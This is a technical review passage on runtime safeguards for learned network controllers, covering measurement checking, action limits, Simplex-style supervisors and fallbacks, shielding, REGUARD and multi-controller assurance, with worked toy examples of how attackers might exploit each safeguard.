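Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is stable can still check its measurements and limit its actions while it runs, and a separate program can take over if the controller starts to fail. These safeguards also work for a controller that keeps learning, because they do not require a proof about its current parameters. But they become part of the control loop, so they can add delay or reduce performance, and an attacker may be able to use them to disrupt the system.

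### Checking the measurements

Authentication proves that a report came from a particular device and that nobody altered it on the way. It would stop the forged acknowledgements used against BBR, and changes to radio reports in transit. However, Meier and colleagues explained in 2019 that widely used protocols would have to change, and that the programmable switches of the time could not do the necessary cryptography. Authentication also does not stop a compromised base station, which holds valid keys, or an attacker who creates bad conditions and reports them honestly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives the example of a phone used to deliberately cause a poor radio channel and then report it truthfully, which passes every cryptographic check.

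A second source of the same information can expose a false report. *CrossCheck* (2026) describes a system that does this for a controller choosing routes in a large wide-area network. The controller receives estimates of how much traffic will flow between each pair of sites. If the estimates for one router add up to 40 gigabits per second, the router's own counters should show about the same amount. The system ran alongside a live network without controlling it and raised no false alarms. It caught one invalid input, which is too few to give a detection rate. In simulation, it caught up to 100% of changes to the traffic estimates that were larger than 5%, and it tolerated errors in up to 30% of the counters and other telemetry. An attacker who knew about the check would have to falsify both sources consistently, or send real traffic to match the false estimate.

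Withstanding q false readings of one quantity takes 2q + 1 meters. If two meters measure the same queue and one is false, readings of 50 and 90 don't show which is correct. If a third meter also reads 50, the 90 must be the false reading. Al-Eryani applies the equivalent rule to a linear system with many states and no measurement noise: a monitor can always recover the true state despite q false measurements only if the state can still be worked out after removing any 2q of the system's measurements.

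In Al-Eryani's model of six cells in a ring, phones supply one load measurement per cell, and a few trusted counters inside the base stations supply others. With two counters on opposite sides of the ring, the monitor tolerated one false measurement. Unexpectedly, it tolerated more when the two counters were adjacent. With three counters, all six phone-based measurements could be false, because load spills over between neighbouring cells and the history of those three counters was enough to work out the load in every cell. A phone can still influence a trusted counter's reading by sending real traffic, but it cannot forge the reading.

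Where there is no second source, a detector can look for abnormal reports. Alimohammadi and colleagues trained a neural network on three hours of reports from an emulated radio network with 50 phones. For some phones and periods, they replaced the real figures with random ones whose average and spread were 1.2 to 1.5 times the real values. The detection rate rose from 62% to 99% as the changes got larger and the detector looked at longer sequences of reports.

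That result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a capable attacker, because the changes were random rather than chosen to avoid it. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes are harder to catch, though they would probably also do less damage. Longer sequences also take more time to collect. The emulator recorded one report per phone per second, so a sequence of ten covers ten seconds, during which a fast radio controller could act many times. The detector only labels a report as suspicious and leaves the response to the application. If the application discards suspicious reports, it has to act on older ones, so an attacker might set off the detector on purpose to lengthen the feedback delay.

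Some attacks drive an unmeasured part of a system out of control while the measured output stays normal, so monitoring the output cannot reveal them. Behnia, Talebi and Abdollahi (2025), in *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior*, check the plant's input for signs of these attacks. They feed the plant's output into a model of the plant and its controller, calculate the action the controller would take, and subtract it from the action that reaches the plant. Under their assumptions, the difference shrinks to zero without an attack and approaches the attacker's signal during one. They tested the method on a simulated system of four water tanks. A network version would need a trustworthy reading of the commands that equipment carries out, because an attacker who could falsify that reading could hide the attack.

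### Limiting the actions

A limit on step size works even when the measurements are false, because it restricts how the controller can respond to them. This example limits each correction to 5 packets in the toy loop with a gain of 1.2 and one step of feedback delay, which diverges without the limit. The table shows the queue's distance from its target.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
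|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |
| Limit of 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The limit replaces a growing swing with a sustained oscillation of 5 packets either side of the target, which an operator might be able to tolerate, but it does not make the operating point stable. A limit of 2 packets would reduce the oscillation to 2 packets either side.

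The limit slows recovery. With a stable gain of 0.4, the same loop brings a surge of 100 packets to within 5 packets of the target in 7 steps without the limit and 19 steps with it. The limit also makes the controller weaker against a persistent attacker. If the controller can remove at most 5 packets per step, an attacker who adds 6 per step makes the queue grow for as long as the attack lasts.

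A minimum wait between actions gives the controller time to measure the effect of one action before taking the next. With a gain of 0.8 and two steps of delay, the toy loop diverges if the controller acts at every step. If it acts at every third step, the deviation falls from 10 to 2 and then to 0.4, and any gain below 2 is stable. An attacker who adds one more step of delay lowers that limit to 1, because each action then relies on a measurement taken before the previous action had any effect. The attacker can also send a burst just after the controller acts, when it must wait to respond.

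Making a controller wait between actions only slows some oscillations. For example, if an autoscaler's thresholds make it add and remove the same machine forever, it will still do so with a waiting period, but less often.

Many autoscalers wait longer before removing capacity than before adding it, including the Kubernetes-style controller that stayed steady when measurements arrived late in the tests by Khilji and colleagues. Against an alternating load, the wait protects users but costs money, which helps an attacker who only wants to run up the bill. Suppose each burst needs ten extra machines for 5 minutes out of every 20. If the autoscaler removed them immediately, the victim would pay for them about a quarter of the time, and users would suffer at the start of each burst. If it waited 15 minutes, the machines would still be there for the next burst, but the victim would pay for them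 all the time. Removing them one by one would fall between the two.

Amazon's outage in October 2025 shows why an automatic safeguard may need its own limit. Health checks that alternated between passing and failing triggered an automatic failover, which took working capacity out of service. According to AWS, engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m., which restored the healthy capacity and resolved the connection errors. AWS then announced a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. This limit could also keep faulty equipment in service longer after a real failure.

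Any safeguard that delays a measurement or an action also brings the loop closer to instability. A loop with a gain of 0.8 is stable with one step of delay. If checking each report adds another step, the gain must stay below 0.618, so the loop diverges even without an attacker. The radio detector takes 40 to 50 milliseconds per check. Alimohammadi and colleagues consider this acceptable, but it is too slow for the fastest radio control loops and would add about a full step of delay to a loop that acts every 50 milliseconds.

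### A supervisor above the controller

Meier and colleagues proposed a separate supervisor that monitors the controller, and compared it to a driving instructor with a driver. The controller sends the supervisor its view of the network. The supervisor compares this view with a model of plausible behaviour, estimates the risk that somebody is manipulating the inputs, and sends back the range of changes the controller may make. The supervisor would run outside the switches that forward traffic, because those switches lack the resources to run such a model.

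A controller that waited for permission before every decision would lose the speed that made it attractive. Meier and colleagues did not specify which decisions could go ahead without waiting, or how to build the model. An attacker who can produce plausible traffic would presumably pass the check. The researchers also suggested hiding the control rules or changing them over time, in addition to the other defences. Their proposal is an outline, and they did not test it.

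Simplex, an older design from safety-critical engineering, is more specific about when to intervene. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts as an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on running systems. The learned controller does not have to be proven safe, because the guarantee comes from the safe controller and the switching rule.

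The monitor has to switch before the system reaches the edge of its permitted range. Take a plant that multiplies any deviation x by 1.25 per step, with a permitted range of 100 and disturbances of up to 2. The safe controller can correct by up to 10 per step, so it can stop the deviation from growing only if

1.25x − 10 + 2 ≤ x, or x ≤ 32.

A deviation of 50 is within the permitted range but may already be beyond recovery. The monitor also has to allow for one last bad action by the learned controller. If that controller can push the wrong way by up to 5, the monitor can leave it in charge only while

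1.25x + 5 + 2 ≤ 32, or x ≤ 20.

Al-Eryani calls these three ranges the safe, recoverable and trigger sets, and notes that applied work often confuses the recoverable range with the safe one. Delay shrinks the trigger range quickly. The monitor has to act at 10.4 if the handover takes effect one step late, and at 2.7 if it takes effect two steps late. With three steps of delay, no trigger is low enough.

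The recoverable range is hard to calculate for real systems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several methods. Some work out in advance a simple test that covers one control period ahead. The test takes little computation to run, but it can be too cautious if the certificate behind it covers too small a region. Other methods extend the calculation while the system runs, and one kind returns to a stored safe plan if the calculation takes too long.

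### Attacking the switch

Using a single threshold to switch between the learned controller and a safe one can cause rapid switching. Suppose the safe controller takes over whenever a queue is more than 20 packets above target, the learned controller adds 3 packets per step, and the safe one removes 3. The queue then alternates between 19 and 22 packets above target, and control switches at every step. If the learned controller regains control only when the queue is less than 10 packets above target, control switches every five steps, but the queue swings between 7 and 22 packets above target. An attacker could cause either pattern by misleading the learned controller just enough to keep pushing the queue up. A longer wait before returning control would reduce the switching but let each successful attack keep the learned controller out of action for longer.

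False measurements can make the monitor switch too late or unnecessarily. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker who falsified two measurements in the six-cell network, where a deviation above 1 meant overload. The monitor could tolerate only one false measurement. With two, several different states were consistent with the same measurements, and the result depended on how the monitor handled the ambiguity.

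| Monitor's response to ambiguous measurements | Largest deviation | Safe controller takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Believes one possible state, which the attacker chooses | 52.9 | never |
| Calculates a single best estimate | 0.77 | step 14 |
| Switches as soon as there is any ambiguity | 0.23 | step 5 |
| Switches if any possible state is beyond the trigger | 0.58 | step 13 |
| Same rule, but using an out-of-date state | 18.5 | step 18 |

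In theory, the best of these rules is to switch if any possible state is beyond the trigger. Without measurement noise, this rule never misses a dangerous state, because the true state is always among the possible ones. It also keeps the learned controller running longer than switching at the first sign of ambiguity does. The last row shows that the guarantee no longer holds if the monitor does not account for the age of its information.

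The attack needed an accurate model of the network. When Al-Eryani introduced a 0.5% error into the attacker's model, the false measurements became detectable in 76% of trials, and a 1% error raised this to 92%. These figures come from a small linear model, and a real network would be harder for both the attacker and the defender to predict.

Even with the best switching rule, an attacker can force a fallback by driving the system to the trigger. The monitor prevents overload, but the network then gets only the safe controller's performance. An attacker could also exploit the fallback's own weaknesses. For example, an operator might choose Cubic as the trusted fallback for Orca, although Cubic performed worse than Orca under random packet loss in the tests by Mazilu and colleagues. If heavy loss triggered the switch, an attacker could drop packets to move the connection to the controller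 that handles loss worse. A fallback therefore needs testing under the conditions that activate it.

One way to reduce unnecessary fallbacks is to let the two controllers cooperate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the learned one for this purpose. Another way is to correct single actions without replacing the controller, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls shielding. A shield might let a learned sender choose its own window but reject any increase that would overfill the queue. Shielding interferes less than a full handover, but it can also switch rapidly between correcting and not correcting.

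### A measured safeguard for learned network controllers

No published test appears to have run a full Simplex design on a live communication network. The best measurements are for REGUARD, a system that makes small corrections. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) tests it on Pensieve for video streaming, Sage for congestion control and Park for sharing work among servers.

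REGUARD first searches for network conditions in which the learned controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written ones. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, for example, Sage got 94% less throughput than BBR. REGUARD then compares the two controllers step by step to find which measurements preceded the bad decisions and whether the learned controller was too aggressive or too cautious, and it builds short rules from the results. If the current measurements match a rule, REGUARD changes the action by a limited amount in the direction that worked for the hand-written controller. Otherwise, it leaves the action alone.

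Under the worst conditions found, the three controllers fell 43–64% short of achievable performance. One round of rules shrank those gaps by 79–85% without hurting performance on ordinary traces, and two more rounds brought the gaps close to normal levels. Retraining Sage on difficult conditions recovered only part of the lost throughput and made Sage slower on ordinary traces.

Hè and colleagues also repeated the search against the protected controllers and found much smaller gaps. This is stronger evidence than only replaying old attacks, as Chen and colleagues did with their retrained version of Orca. But the search changes the network and leaves the measurements accurate. An attacker who could falsify the measurements might keep a rule from triggering, or trigger one when the controller's original action was right. The results also concern performance, not stability, and a rule that switches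 on and off as a measurement crosses its threshold could itself start an oscillation.

### Rechecking decisions across several controllers

A supervisor for one controller can approve an action that another controller then makes unsafe. Timing alone can cause this, as it did at the start of Amazon's outage. Several copies of a program were updating the address records of the DynamoDB database. Each copy checked once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy ran so slowly that another applied a newer plan before the slow copy finished. AWS explains that the slow copy's check was out of date by then, so its old plan overwrote the new one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left the service with no addresses.

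Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind every automated decision and rechecking them until the action takes effect, and sometimes afterwards. In their notation a decision is

d = (a, α, δ),

where a is the action, α the conditions it assumes and δ the resources and other controllers it depends on. The decision remains valid only while the network meets the conditions in α and the dependencies in δ have not changed too much.

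In one example, a controller is about to switch off a radio carrier, a band of frequencies that a base station uses, because traffic is low. Before it does so, another controller predicts a surge and requests more capacity. A shared assurance layer would detect that the assumption of low traffic no longer holds, and would reduce the carrier's power rather than switch it off. If no such compromise were available, the layer could delay or reject the action. If the carrier was already off, the layer could turn it back on, provided somebody had prepared a way to do so.

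Because a neural network's decisions don't come with a list of the assumptions behind them, Belter and Głąbowski would start with rules that operators write and a record of the managed network's state at each decision. Estimates of which inputs influenced the decision could be added, along with a history of when similar decisions had worked. Until there was better evidence, the layer would treat a decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stayed the same, which could block many harmless actions in a busy network.

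The checks also have to fit into the time available:

decision time + checking time + time to carry out the action ≤ length of the control cycle.

If a radio application has 100 milliseconds and uses 60 to decide and 20 to act, 20 are left for checking. Checking every pair among 20 controllers takes 190 comparisons, so the design compares only controllers that share a resource and runs deeper analysis in the background. If time runs out, it rejects the lower-priority action.

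Belter and Głąbowski present a design without an experimental evaluation, so they have not measured how long the checks take, how many conflicts they catch or how often they block a good decision. They also do not report how the layer behaves under attack. An attacker who misled a high-priority controller could use the layer to overrule the others. Intermittent false traffic forecasts could make the layer switch the same carrier off and on repeatedly, causing a forced oscillation. A minimum wait between reversals would slow the switching, but it would also delay the response to true forecasts.
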